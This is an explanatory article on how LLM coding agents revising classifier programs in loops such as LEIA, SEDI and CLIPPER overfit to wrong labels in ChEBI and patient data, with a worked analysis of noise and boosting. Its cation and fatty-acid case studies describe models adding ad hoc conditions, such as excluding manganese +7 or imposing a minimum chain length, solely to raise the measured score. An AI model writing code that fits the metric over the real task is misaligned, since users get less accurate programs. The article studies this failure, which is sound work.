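# How LLM coding agents overfit to wrong training labels when they revise classifier programs

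## How a language model writes and revises a classifier program

A classifier is a procedure that takes an example and assigns it a class, such as spam or not spam, hypertensive or not, alkane or some other molecule. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behavior is determined by a very long list of numbers. A classifier program is instead written in ordinary code, often a page or so of conditions that a person can read. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write and revise these programs. To revise one, the model receives a score and some of the examples the program got wrong, then writes a new version that should do better. A model that writes, runs and revises code in a loop is called a coding agent, though in several of the systems below the steps follow a fixed script and the model decides only what goes into the code.

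The score measures how well the program's output matches the labels, which are the answers that people or databases have attached to the examples. In a large dataset, some labels are usually wrong, and a program that classifies a mislabeled example correctly gets a lower score. The model can recover the lost score by adding a condition that repeats the labeling mistake. The program then overfits to wrong labels, meaning that its score rises while its code becomes a less accurate description of the class.

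### Why write a classifier as code

A language model can also classify each example directly, without writing a program. For a few hundred examples, that is probably the better choice. *Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence* (Mungall, Malik and colleagues, 2025) addresses a larger task. It uses ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest), a database in which curators have sorted almost 200,000 chemical structures into thousands of classes, largely by hand. Other chemical databases contain hundreds of millions of structures, and calling a model for each one would be very expensive.

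A program costs money once, when the model writes it. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, had a model write programs that grade how relevant a document is to a search topic. They paid 17 to 49 US cents per topic for the writing and nothing for the grading. Code is also fast. Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, had a model write text-matching rules that find personal details in court decisions. The rules took 0.6 milliseconds per document, while prompting the same model directly took roughly 1,500. The rules were more accurate than direct prompting on details with a fixed format, such as dates and case numbers, but less accurate on names of people and organisations.

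A language model can give different results for identical inputs, even when its *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its output, is 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) explains that the way graphics processors run calculations in parallel can change the result. The variation may be small (three runs of GPT-5 in that paper all succeeded about 96% of the time), but ordinary classifier code gives the same result every time it runs on the same input.

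For many users the main attraction is that they can read the thing. Aldeia, Herman and La Cava (2025), in *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension*, wanted programs that pick out patients with a given condition from their health records, and wanted clinicians to be able to inspect the rules before relying on them. Mungall and colleagues went a step further and made every program return a reason along with its answer. The hand-written example that Mungall and colleagues print in their preprint recognises alkanes, which are molecules made only of carbon and hydrogen, with single bonds and no rings. Simplified, and without a final count of the hydrogen atoms, it comes to this:

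```python
def is_alkane(molecule):
    if has_atoms_besides_carbon_and_hydrogen(molecule):
        return False, "some other element is present"
    if has_double_or_triple_bond(molecule):
        return False, "not all bonds are single"
    if has_ring(molecule):
        return False, "there is a ring"
    return True, "fits the definition"
```

Every test in the program follows from the definition of an alkane. If someone added a line that returns False for any molecule with exactly eleven carbon atoms, that line would have no basis in the definition. It would be a special-case condition, which only changes the result for a few examples. A chemist reading the code would spot it at once, but might miss it in a longer program with thirty chemical thresholds.

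### The LEIA loop

Mungall and colleagues call their procedure Learn-Execute-Iterate-Adapt, or LEIA. It runs separately for each chemical class and goes like this:

1. The system builds a prompt. It contains the written definition of the class, some of the molecules that ChEBI places in the class, and the alkane program as a pattern to follow. Each molecule appears as a name and a SMILES string, a notation that spells out a chemical structure in text.
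2. The model reasons in writing and then produces a Python function, which takes a SMILES string and returns true or false with a short explanation.
3. The system runs the function on all the training examples, members and non-members alike, and computes an F1 score (defined below). Code that crashes scores zero.
4. If the score is under 0.8, the model gets its program back, together with misclassified molecules, the explanation the program gave for each, and any error messages. It writes a new version, and the system returns to step 3.
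5. The loop stops when a program reaches 0.8 or when the model has used up four attempts.

The first prompt contains only members of the class. Negative examples appear later, as molecules that the program accepted but ChEBI does not list under the class. Every structure that ChEBI does not list under a class counts as a negative example for it, so there are a great many negatives. The dataset held 177,875 structures, and some classes had as few as 25 members. If a molecule belongs to a class but a curator has not filed it there, the loop treats it as a non-member and counts accepting it as an error.

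Mungall and colleagues ran the procedure on 346 classes with six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For two of the models they added a stricter run, with a threshold of 0.9 and up to six attempts. The loop worked as intended for glycerophosphocholines, a group of molecules important in human health. The first program scored 0.89, and scores then rose gradually, except for a drop on the second-to-last attempt, until the fifth program reached 0.97. This run presumably used the stricter setting, because a first score of 0.89 would have ended a run at the ordinary threshold. The final program is short and accepts a molecule if it finds any of three structural patterns.

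LEIA follows what Mungall and colleagues call a "predefined workflow" rather than choosing its own steps. They say they chose this design so that they could compare models and settings on equal terms. The model cannot look up a molecule in the literature or correct a label, so it can raise the score only by changing the code.

### Precision, recall and F1

The F1 score combines two simpler measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose the database labels 50 of 1,000 molecules as members of a class. A program accepts 60 of the 1,000, and 40 of those have the label.

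| | Labelled as a member | Labelled as a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepts | 40 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) |
| Program rejects | 10 false negatives (FN) | 930 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of accepted molecules that carry the label, TP / (TP + FP), here 40/60 or 0.67. Recall is the share of labelled members that the program accepts, TP / (TP + FN), here 40/50 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low. It simplifies to

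F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

which gives 80/110, or 0.73. Under LEIA's rules this program goes back for revision.

F1 is useful for rare classes because its formula leaves out true negatives. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that match the labels, would be 97% here, but a useless program that rejects every molecule would still be 95% accurate, and its F1 would be zero. Both columns of the table refer to labels, so a "false positive" is a molecule that the program accepts and the label marks as negative. The calculation does not show whether the program or the label is wrong.

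### The SEDI loop for patient records

Aldeia and colleagues built a similar loop for medicine, using a strategy they call synthesize, execute, debug, instruct (SEDI). Their data came from about 1,200 patients of one health system in Pennsylvania and covered three conditions: high blood pressure, high blood pressure with low potassium, and high blood pressure that resists treatment. Each program takes a patient's record as a row of numbers, such as the number of high readings the patient had while taking three different drugs, and returns a probability instead of a yes or no.

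If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. If it runs, the model gets up to 10 false positives and up to 10 false negatives, picked at random from the program's errors on the training patients, with instructions to lower the probability for the false positives and raise it for the false negatives. The model is also told whether its last change helped. This repeats for up to 10 rounds, so the model sees at most 200 misclassified cases. The system saves every version and at the end selects the one that did best on the training data.

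Instead of F1, SEDI reports to the model the rates of false positives and false negatives and two measures suited to probabilities, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible cut-offs. All of these measures, like F1, are calculated as if the labels were correct, so the choice of measure matters less for label noise than it may seem. The two loops differ more in how they end. LEIA accepts the first program that is good enough, while SEDI can keep prompting the model to improve a program that is already good. Experiments are needed to show whether those later revisions help with new patients.

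### Which data guide the revisions

A program can score well on the examples used to build it and badly on new ones, so researchers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets. The model can see the program's individual errors on the training set. It does not see individual errors on the validation set, but the program's score on that set guides revision or determines which version to keep. The test set is used only once, after all revision and selection are finished. Some papers use these terms differently. For example, Mungall and colleagues set aside 20% of their structures for "validation", but they scored programs on them only after the learning had ended, which makes them a test set.

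LEIA and SEDI both use the training score to guide revision. The model sees the program's errors on the training examples, and the system scores each new version on the same examples to judge whether it is better. Aldeia and colleagues used a validation score only after revision had ended. They compared the finished programs on patients left out of the training portion and picked one for a final test on 300 unseen patients.

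*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a system that also relies mainly on training scores. CLIPPER prompts a model for one rule at a time and scores each rule on the full training set. Before each new prompt, it gives more weight to the examples that the existing rules misclassify. A quarter of the data is held out as a test set.

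Other systems use a validation score to decide which programs to keep. In RuleChef, the model sees failures from the training part only, but the system keeps a revision only if F1 on held-out examples does not fall or precision improves. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes many programs from the training examples, and the system picks the one with the fewest validation errors. The model never receives any validation results.

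At the other extreme, *ScaFE* (Wang and Ye, 2026) sends validation results back to the model after every round, though only as totals and never for individual patients. ScaFE tells two kinds of scar apart in photographs. The model writes code that measures features of the image, and a conventional statistical learner makes the final decision, so these are not whole classifier programs. Wang and Ye acknowledge that a validation set consulted repeatedly becomes an "optimization set", and that only the sealed test set gives a fair estimate of performance on new cases.

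### Overfitting and two kinds of wrong label

Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold for examples in general. It can happen even when every label is correct. For example, if two spam messages in a training set happened to arrive at 3:17 a.m., a program that flags every message arriving at that time has overfitted. Much of the research on overfitting concerns coincidences like this, and its results do not automatically apply to label noise, which means mistaken labels.

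One of the two forms of label noise is random error, which follows no pattern visible in the input. For example, a clerk might tick the wrong box in one patient file out of fifty, with nothing in those files to distinguish them from the others. Code can reproduce such errors only by singling out individual patients, say by an unusual combination of age and blood pressure.

Systematic label errors follow a pattern. One of the labelling rules that Aldeia and colleagues used counts patients as hypertensive if their records contain at least two diagnosis codes for hypertension. The definition is clear, but as a test of who really has high blood pressure it would miss every patient whose doctor prescribed the drugs but never entered the code. A program can learn this kind of error as a general rule, without memorising individual patients. Mungall and colleagues also found systematic errors in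 ChEBI's labels for positively charged molecules, as well as individual molecules missing from a class where they belonged.

The invented table above shows how either kind can affect a revision loop. Suppose 10 of the 20 false positives belong to the class but the database fails to list them. The program then has 50 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, for a true F1 of 0.83. Its F1 measured against the labels is only 0.73, so it goes back to the model for revision. The model adds a condition that excludes only those 10 molecules. The measured F1 rises to 0.80, which is high enough to stop the loop, but the true F1 has dropped from 0.83 to 0.73.

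## How wrong labels in a chemical database led to over-complex programs

Mungall and colleagues expected some chemical classes to be easy. If a class has a short definition that refers only to the structure of the molecule, a capable model should be able to write a program that agrees with every label. But no program got a perfect score. To find out why, they picked several easy classes by hand and found that some of the labels were wrong. For two classes, positively charged molecules and a group of fatty acids, they give enough detail to show how the wrong labels affected the code.

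### The C3PO data

The collection of programs and the dataset behind it are both called C3PO, short for ChEBI Chemical Classifier Programs Ontology. The dataset comes from version 237 of ChEBI, and 35,575 of its 177,875 structures made up the test set. The dataset includes the 1,364 classes that had a written definition and between 25 and 5,000 members. Mungall and colleagues picked their 346 from these because other biological databases also refer to them. Most classes in C3PO are small, with a median of 90 members according to *Benchmark Summarization*, a notebook that accompanies the data.

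ChEBI's classes form a hierarchy. When a curator files a molecule under a class, the molecule also becomes a member of every class above it, so one misplaced link can create several wrong labels. For example, ChEBI once listed octadecanedioic acid under octadecane. Octadecane is a long-chain alkane, and long-chain alkanes are alkanes, so the acid counted as an alkane despite its four oxygen atoms. ChEBI has since corrected the entry.

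ChEBI also rates how carefully its entries have been checked, giving three stars to those its own curators have reviewed, two to those imported from another source, and one to preliminary data. There are about twice as many two-star entries as three-star ones. Mungall and colleagues used entries with every rating because they expected more training data to give better programs. They now think this was probably a mistake, based on the errors they found, but they did not train any programs on three-star entries alone to compare.

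Wrong labels cannot explain all of the low scores. The average F1 on the training set was only 0.465, and many of the hardest classes are hard for other reasons. For example, ChEBI classifies some terpenoids, a large family of natural products, by structure and others by the biological pathway that produces them. A program given only the structure cannot determine the pathway.

### Cations

A cation is a positively charged atom or molecule. ChEBI defines the class as any species "having one or more elementary charges of the proton", and RDKit, the chemistry library that the programs use, has a built-in function that returns a molecule's overall charge. A correct program therefore needs little more than this:

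```python
def is_cation(molecule):
    return net_charge(molecule) > 0
```

The model's first program was short and logically valid, but its F1 was only 0.6. If the program classified every molecule correctly, that score would mean there were four wrongly labelled molecules for every three correctly labelled cations. The wrongly labelled molecules would be either cations missing from the class or other molecules wrongly placed in it. Even so, they would make up less than 4% of the dataset, because the class has at most 5,000 labelled members.

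The model revised the program five more times. Before the final version it wrote a summary of its reasoning, which Mungall and colleagues reproduce. The sketch below follows that summary and is not the program itself:

```python
def is_cation(molecule):
    charge = net_charge(molecule)
    if is_single_atom(molecule):
        return charge > 0 and not is_manganese_7_plus(molecule)
    if charge == 0:
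        return (has_permanent_positive_group(molecule)
                and has_phosphorus(molecule)
                and carbon_count(molecule) >= 30)
    if charge == 1 and charge_is_on_protonated_amine(molecule):
        return molecular_weight(molecule) >= 200
    return charge > 0
```

The strangest part of the program is the middle, which accepts some molecules with no overall charge. The model added this because it had seen many phosphatidylcholines among the errors. These cell-membrane lipids are zwitterions, meaning that they have a positive charge in one place and a negative charge in another, which cancel out, but ChEBI counted many of them as cations. Accepting every zwitterion with a permanent positive group would have let in small ones that ChEBI did not count as cations, so the model also required a phosphorus atom, which these lipids have in their head group, and at least 30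 carbon atoms, which they have because of their long tails. Both tests are reasonable ways to recognise a membrane lipid, but they have nothing to do with whether a molecule is positively charged.

The weight limit deals with errors in the opposite direction. Amines are nitrogen compounds that can pick up a hydrogen ion from water, which gives them a charge of +1. Many small amines in this charged form were missing from the cation class, so accepting them lowered the score. The model's example is dimethylethanolamine, which weighs about 90 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about 1). The model set the limit at roughly 200 daltons, and its explanation was that the charge on such molecules depends on the acidity of their surroundings. This is true but doesn't support the rule, because ChEBI has separate entries for the charged and uncharged forms of many molecules, and the charged form is a cation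 by definition. An amine of 250 daltons also gains and loses hydrogen ions in the same way as one of 90, but the program accepts only the heavier one.

The third condition rejects manganese with a charge of +7, although the program generally accepts positively charged single atoms. Nothing in the definition excludes this ion, and the model called the exclusion "ad hoc". The condition appears to exist for a single database entry, whereas the other two cover whole families of molecules and so fit systematic label errors.

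Mungall and colleagues checked the members of the class and found many charge errors. One was 2'-hydroxyrifampicin(1-), a relative of the antibiotic rifampicin, which ChEBI listed as a cation even though the "1-" in its name indicates a negative charge. MetaNetX's *2'-N-hydroxyrifampicin* entry, in a separate database of metabolites, also gives the charge as -1. The mistake appeared in ChEBI's written definition as well as its hierarchy. ZB MED's *All terms in CHEBI*, an undated copy of ChEBI on a German medical library's server, describes the molecule as an "organic cation", while ZFIN's *2'-hydroxyrifampicin(1-)* page, based on another copy, has "organic anion".

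The final cation program would probably still reject this molecule, because its overall charge is negative and none of the conditions in the model's summary covers that. The program had therefore memorised only the wrong labels that were common enough, or simple enough, to describe in a line of code.

Mistakes about charge are easy to make in ChEBI because many molecules have several entries that differ only by a hydrogen ion, and curators have to file each form in its own branch of the hierarchy. Mungall and colleagues found a negatively charged phosphatidylserine, another membrane lipid, in the branch for the neutral form. They reported such cases to ChEBI, whose curators fixed them one at a time.

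Mungall and colleagues built an ensemble by taking, for each class, the program with the highest training score across all runs. The ensemble's F1 for cations was 0.78, and Chebifier, a neural network trained on ChEBI to do the same job, scored 0.81. Mungall and colleagues found both results surprisingly low for such a simple class. Both scores measure agreement with ChEBI's labels, including the wrong ones, and Chebifier also learned from ChEBI's labels. The one-line charge test could therefore be more accurate than either of them despite its lower score. Finding out would require correcting the labels and scoring all three again, which Mungall and colleagues did not do. The case shows what kind of code the wrong labels produced, but not how much accuracy was lost.

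### 2-hydroxy fatty acids

In the other case, a much smaller labelling mistake affected a specific molecule in the test set. A fatty acid is a chain of carbon atoms with an acid group at one end. A 2-hydroxy fatty acid also has a hydroxy group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) on the carbon next to the acid group. ChEBI's definition has no other requirements, such as a minimum chain length.

L-isoleucic acid fits this definition. It has a chain of five carbons, with a hydroxy group on the second carbon and one more carbon as a side branch. But nobody had filed its imported two-star entry under 2-hydroxy fatty acid, so the loop counted an error when the model's early programs followed the definition and accepted the molecule.

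One such error lowers F1 very little. The class has 59 labelled members, so about 47 of them should be in the training set. A program that accepted all 47 and also L-isoleucic acid would have an F1 of 94/95, or 0.99, and the loop would have stopped there. The early programs must have had other errors that kept them below the threshold. L-isoleucic acid could then appear in the feedback alongside genuine mistakes, and nothing in the prompt distinguished it from them.

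According to Mungall and colleagues, the model's written reasoning shows that it made up a complicated rule to exclude L-isoleucic acid. They noticed the rule only because of an odd result on the test set. The program had rejected (2R,3S)-2-hydroxy-3-methylpentanoic acid, a correctly labeled three-star molecule, with the explanation "Saturated fatty acid chain too short (5 carbons; require at least 8)".

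ZFIN's *L-Isoleucic acid* page gives the acid's systematic name as (2S,3S)-2-hydroxy-3-methylpentanoic acid. The two molecules' names differ by one letter because the molecules have the same atoms joined in the same order and differ only in how the groups around one carbon are arranged in space. A rule about chain length therefore cannot exclude the molecule with the missing label without also excluding the correctly labelled one.

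The labels were also inconsistent with each other. The C3PO notebook shows that the class included a third version of the same molecule, whose entry doesn't specify its arrangement in space. ChEBI thus counted two of the three versions as members and excluded the other, for no chemical reason. The notebook also lists a member with a five-carbon chain that contains double bonds. The program's explanation mentions only saturated chains, which have no double bonds, so the model may have worded its rule that way to accept this molecule.

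Since the whole class has 59 members, only about 12 should be in the test set, so each one a program wrongly rejects lowers recall by around 8 percentage points. Mungall and colleagues say the rule worsened performance on the test set, but they do not give the class's scores with and without it.

The early programs accepted L-isoleucic acid, and the model's reasoning connects the later minimum-length rule to that molecule. This is better evidence that the missing label led to the rule than the code alone would provide. The model might still have added a minimum length with the correct label, since many well-known fatty acids have long chains and a model may expect that. Rerunning the loop with the label corrected would give stronger evidence, ideally over several runs, because a model can write different programs from the same prompt. Mungall and colleagues report no such run. They did report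 the missing label to ChEBI, and the curators confirmed that L-isoleucic acid belongs in the class.

### How many of the labels were wrong

Nobody has measured the overall error rate in the dataset. The closest available evidence is a review that Mungall and colleagues describe in their preprint but not in the published article. They took the classes whose best program had scored at least 0.8 and sampled up to three false positives and three false negatives from each. Several language models then assessed these molecules, some using a literature search or a picture of the structure. The program and the models agreed in 221 cases. A ChEBI curator, who is also a co-author, reviewed all 221 and judged the label wrong in 42% of them.

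The 42% error rate applies only to the sampled molecules, not to ChEBI as a whole. Most labels in the dataset were not sampled, and those that were sampled were more likely to be wrong, because a fairly good program had classified each molecule differently from the database and the language models had agreed with the program. The preprint also reports that the curator agreed with the language models in 84% of cases, which seems inconsistent with the 42%. If the program and the models both contradicted the label in all 221 cases, the curator should have agreed with the models only when rejecting the label, which happened 42% of the time. Either the sample included cases where the models supported the label, or one of the percentages refers to something else.

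Even so, wrong labels seem to have been common among the better programs' errors in the review, so the cation and fatty acid cases were probably not rare exceptions.

It is less clear whether wrong labels usually damage the code. One case in the review was octadecanedioic acid, the molecule that ChEBI had wrongly listed as an alkane. The best alkane program rejected it and gave the right reason, that it contains atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. This is a poor test, because the hand-written example in every prompt was a correct alkane program, so the model already had the answer for this class. Mungall and colleagues also chose which classes to examine by looking for surprisingly low scores, which is a good way to find damage but not to estimate how often it happens.

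### Wax esters and icosanoids

A strange threshold in the code does not always come from a wrong label. Wax esters are made by joining a fatty acid to a long-chain alcohol. The best program for this class scored 0.94 on the training set and required the part from the alcohol to have at least 12 carbons. It therefore rejected decyl palmitate, which ChEBI lists as a wax ester, because that part has only 10.

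No label is plainly wrong here, although, as in the fatty acid case, a program with a minimum chain length rejects a short molecule that the database accepts. Chemists usually expect wax esters to have chains of at least 12 carbons, but many also call decyl palmitate a wax ester, and ChEBI's written definition does not mention length. According to Mungall and colleagues, the training set contained no wax esters with shorter chains, so the model had no evidence that ChEBI would accept one. They call the program "arguably correct". A chemist would have trouble telling from the code alone which of the two programs had a distorted minimum and which had a defensible one. The difference is in where the limits came from, which can be seen only with the earlier versions of the program and the model's reasoning.

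Correct labels can also make a program worse. Icosanoids are signalling molecules that the body makes from fatty acids with 20 carbons. The first program for this class, which Mungall and colleagues print in full, required exactly 20 carbons. But the body can shorten an icosanoid after making it, and ChEBI rightly includes some with only 18. When the loop returned one of these as an error, the model loosened the carbon test. The later program accepted octadecanedioic acid, which also has 18 carbons but is not an icosanoid.

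In the first program, only the test for 20 carbons excluded octadecanedioic acid. The program also required two to six double bonds, at least two oxygen atoms, a weight between 300 and 400 daltons and one of three common chemical groups. The acid passes all of these tests, meeting the double-bond requirement because the program counted the carbon-oxygen double bonds in its two acid groups. No label had misled the model in this case. ChEBI defines icosanoids by their origin, but the program could only check their structure.

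## Why feedback on errors comes to consist mostly of wrong labels

The first cation program checked only for a positive charge, which is all the definition requires. If that program was as correct as it looks, every error the loop returned to the model was a mistake in ChEBI. This case is extreme, but in any loop, wrong labels make up a growing share of the feedback as the program improves, because its real errors get fixed and the wrong labels remain.

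### The share of label errors in the feedback

Suppose that every label is either yes or no and that a random fraction h of the labels are wrong. A program gives the wrong answer on a fraction e of the examples, and its mistakes have nothing to do with which labels are wrong. The loop reports an error whenever the program and the label disagree, which can happen in two ways:

- The program is right and the label is wrong, for a fraction h(1 − e) of the examples.
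- The program is wrong and the label is right, for a fraction e(1 − h).

If both are wrong, they agree, and the loop reports nothing. The share of reported errors that are really label errors is therefore

h(1 − e) / [h(1 − e) + e(1 − h)]

With 10,000 examples and 5% of the labels wrong, this gives:

| True error rate of the program | Label errors reported | Genuine errors reported | Share of label errors |
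|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 495 | 95 | 84% |

The number of label errors barely changes, but the genuine errors fall by a factor of 20. A model that receives 20 randomly chosen errors would get three or four wrong labels with the weakest program and about 17 with the best one. Its instructions are the same in both cases. (The same arithmetic makes a good program's errors a sensible place to look for wrong labels.)

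This can happen even when wrong labels are rare. When both rates are small, the ratio of label errors to genuine errors is roughly h/e, so most of the feedback is wrong once the program is more accurate than the labels. If only 0.2% of labels are wrong and the program errs on 0.1% of examples, the feedback contains two wrong labels for every genuine mistake. Error rates this low are normal for rare chemical classes.

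Wrong labels distort the overall score less than they distort the list of errors. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes a program's risk, which is its error rate against the truth, from its disagreement rate with labels that may be wrong. If a random fraction h of the labels is wrong, a program with risk e has an expected disagreement rate of h + (1 − 2h)e, which is 23%, 9.5% and 5.9% for the three programs in the table. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, a program with a lower risk also has a lower expected disagreement rate, so on average the scores rank programs correctly. But this assumes that the programs do not depend on which labels are wrong. If a model has written code to match particular wrong labels, its program can have a lower disagreement rate on those examples and a higher risk.

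### When the program shares the labels' mistakes

Independence is plausible for a clerk's random slips and a first draft based mostly on a definition. It is less plausible if some cases are hard for annotators and programs alike. Let b be the fraction of examples on which both are wrong. The share of label errors in the feedback is then

(h − b) / (h + e − 2b)

and the earlier formula is the special case b = he. More overlap always makes the list of reported errors shorter. It raises the share of label errors if the program is more accurate than the labels and lowers it if the program is less accurate. For example, with h = 5%, e = 20% and b = 4%, only 6% of the reported errors are label errors, instead of 17%.

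Revising a program can itself create overlap between its errors and the label errors. Suppose that 400 of the 495 label errors reported for the program with a true error rate of 1% follow a pattern, as many of ChEBI's charge errors did, and the model adds a condition that reproduces those 400. The reported errors fall from 590 to 190 and the disagreement rate drops from 5.9% to 1.9%, but the true error rate rises from 1% to 5%. The feedback also appears more reliable than before, because half of the reported errors are now genuine. The 400 new mistakes are not reported because the program and the labels agree on them, so nothing in later feedback would prompt the model to remove the condition.

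### Boosting with SLIPPER and CLIPPER

Concentrating on errors is also the idea behind boosting, a much older method that builds a classifier out of many simple ones. After adding each one, a boosting algorithm gives more weight to the training examples that are still misclassified, so that the next addition focuses on them. The finished classifier takes a weighted vote. The best-known version is AdaBoost, from the 1990s. Cohen and Singer (1999), in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner*, used a variant of it to build sets of if-then rules and called their system SLIPPER. CLIPPER, the system in which Kumar and colleagues have a language model write each rule, keeps SLIPPER's outer loop:

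1. Each of the n training examples starts with weight 1/n. (CLIPPER first adjusts the weights if one class is larger than the other.)
2. The system obtains a rule, which covers some examples and abstains on the rest. Let p be the total weight of the covered examples labelled as members, and q that of the covered examples labelled as non-members.
3. The rule gets a confidence C = ½ ln[(p + ε) / (q + ε)], where ε = 1/(2n) keeps C finite when q is zero.
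4. For every covered example, the system multiplies the weight by e^(−C) if the label is "member" and by e^(C) if it is "non-member". It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and returns to step 2.

To classify a new example, the system adds up the confidences of all the rules that cover it and predicts "member" if the sum is positive. Ordinary rules have only positive confidences, and any negative confidence comes from a default rule that covers every example.

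The two systems get the rule differently. SLIPPER adds conditions one at a time, using about two thirds of the training data by weight, and then prunes the rule on the remaining third. CLIPPER, which has no pruning step, draws up to 100 examples, favouring those with high weights, and shows them to the model with their labels. It prompts the model to write one rule that captures a large cluster with more positives than negatives and to leave other examples for later rounds.

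CLIPPER tests each rule before accepting it. It computes √p − √q for the rule on the whole training set and compares this with the default rule's value, which is the difference between √P and √Q, where P and Q are the total weights of the two labelled classes. If the new rule has a higher value, CLIPPER keeps it. Otherwise it adjusts the default rule's confidence and reweights every example accordingly. Cohen and Singer derived this measure from boosting theory, in which rules with higher values reduce a bound on the training error faster.

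SLIPPER chooses the number of rounds by five-fold cross-validation. It trains on four fifths of the training data, measures the error on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. It then picks the number of rounds with the lowest average error, up to a limit of 100, and takes the smaller number in a tie. To save model calls, CLIPPER runs this procedure with SLIPPER's rule search instead of its own and uses the resulting number, with a minimum of two rounds. The number therefore depends on how quickly SLIPPER starts to overfit, and a language model may start sooner or later.

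### The weight of one mislabelled molecule

An invented example shows how the weights affect a wrong label. In it, 500 of 1,000 molecules belong to a class. The database mislabels 5% of the molecules, listing 25 members as non-members and 25 non-members as members. Suppose that every rule the model writes covers only true members, and that the wrong labels are spread evenly among them. The table tracks one member that the database lists as a non-member.

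| Round | Addition | Confidence | Weight of the molecule (start = 1) | Share of all weight on the 50 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.0 | 5% |
| 1 | Rule covering 300 members, including this one | 1.46 | 5.2 | 12% |
| 2 | Rule covering the other 200 members | 1.45 | 6.0 | 18% |
| 3 | Default rule | −0.73 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 4 | Rule covering all 500 members | 0.74 | 8.7 | 32% |
| 5 | Default rule | −0.37 | 6.4 | 32% |
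| 6 | Rule covering all 500 members | 0.37 | 9.7 | 41% |

In round 1, the rule covers 285 molecules labelled as members and 15 labelled as non-members, so p = 0.285 and q = 0.015. The resulting confidence of 1.46 multiplies the mislabelled molecule's weight by 4.3, and rescaling raises that factor to 5.2. The default rule lowers the weight in rounds 3 and 5 because it votes for the wrong label.

After round 3, the rules classify all 1,000 molecules correctly, so every later revision is a reaction to wrong labels. The incentive to fit those labels also grows. Leaving out the 15 mislabelled members in round 1 would have raised the rule's √p − √q from 0.41 to 0.53, while leaving out all 25 in round 4 would raise it from 0.33 to 0.64. By the end of round 5, about a quarter of the 100 examples that CLIPPER draws for its next prompt would have wrong labels, compared with 5 in an unweighted sample.

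CLIPPER's acceptance test would not prevent the model from fitting wrong labels. At the start of round 4, the two labelled classes have almost equal weight, so the default rule scores close to zero and nearly any rule can beat it. A rule that covers only one molecule, a non-member wrongly labelled as a member, would pass with a score of 0.06. Its confidence of 1.06 would outweigh the default rule's −0.73 and make the classifier wrong about that molecule.

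### What researchers found about boosting and noise

In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (1999) made 0, 5, 10 or 20% of the labels in nine datasets wrong at random, then compared boosted and bagged trees with a single tree. With no added noise, boosted trees did significantly better than the single tree on six datasets and worse on none. At 20% noise, they did better on three and worse on six. Bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample and never singles out errors, did better than the single tree on four datasets with no added noise and on seven at 20% noise, and it did not do worse on any dataset at any noise level. Dietterich chose datasets on which the methods had already differed, and his significance test was prone to false alarms, but neither is likely to explain such a large reversal.

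He also tracked the weights on one dataset, where the corrupted examples made up 20% of the training data but soon carried half of the total weight. In the invented example, the wrong labels' share of the weight is also moving toward half, because a correct rule stops being useful to the booster when the wrong labels weigh as much as the right ones.

The usual explanation at the time was that AdaBoost increases weights too aggressively, and several later boosters used gentler schemes. Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that gentler weighting is not enough. Their theorem applies to boosters that choose voting weights by minimising the sum of a penalty φ(m) over the training examples. The margin m is positive if the vote agrees with the label, and its absolute value is larger the more decisive the vote. AdaBoost's penalty is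 e^(−m), while LogitBoost, one of the gentler methods, uses ln(1 + e^(−m)). The theorem covers every penalty that is convex, has a continuous derivative, never rises as the margin grows, is still falling at m = 0 and approaches zero for large margins.

For any such penalty, and any rate of random label errors above zero and below one half, Long and Servedio construct a dataset that the booster can classify perfectly when the labels are clean, but with the label errors it gets half of the examples wrong. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds does not help. With a fixed cap on the total size of the voting weights, the error can still come arbitrarily close to one half.

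The main construction needs only four examples, all positive, and two base classifiers. One example has a large margin under the correct rule, so a wrong label on it incurs a very large penalty. The booster reduces this penalty by moving away from the correct rule. A second example influences the direction of that move, and the booster then misclassifies the other two examples, which are identical and have small margins.

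The theorem's construction depends on the penalty and the noise rate, so it does not imply that boosting fails on every noisy dataset. The theorem also applies to idealised boosters, and Long and Servedio point out that the published algorithms can differ from these in details such as step size. The proof uses base classifiers that give graded answers, which left open whether boosters could cope with noise if their base classifiers could only answer yes or no. Long and Servedio tested this by running AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost with yes-or-no classifiers on 100 artificial datasets with 10% of labels wrong. The average training errors were 33%, 30% and 27% respectively. Before the label errors were added, a majority vote over the 21 input features would have classified every example correctly.

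The result does not hold for all boosters. BrownBoost uses a non-convex penalty, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) gives experimental evidence that it copes with random errors. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that Long and Servedio's readers blamed the wrong component. On the same data, a convex booster that builds decision trees instead of a weighted sum learns the best possible classifier at any noise level below one half. The weighted sum fails because it is too rigid to fit all four examples with a low penalty.

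The failure that Long and Servedio proved is probably not the main danger for a classifier program, because ordinary code, with its nested conditions, resembles a decision tree more than a weighted sum. But Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner sees every possible input, with right labels outnumbering wrong ones on each. A real training set usually contains each molecule or patient only once. If that single label is wrong, no right labels outnumber it, and a flexible program can contain an exception that fits it.

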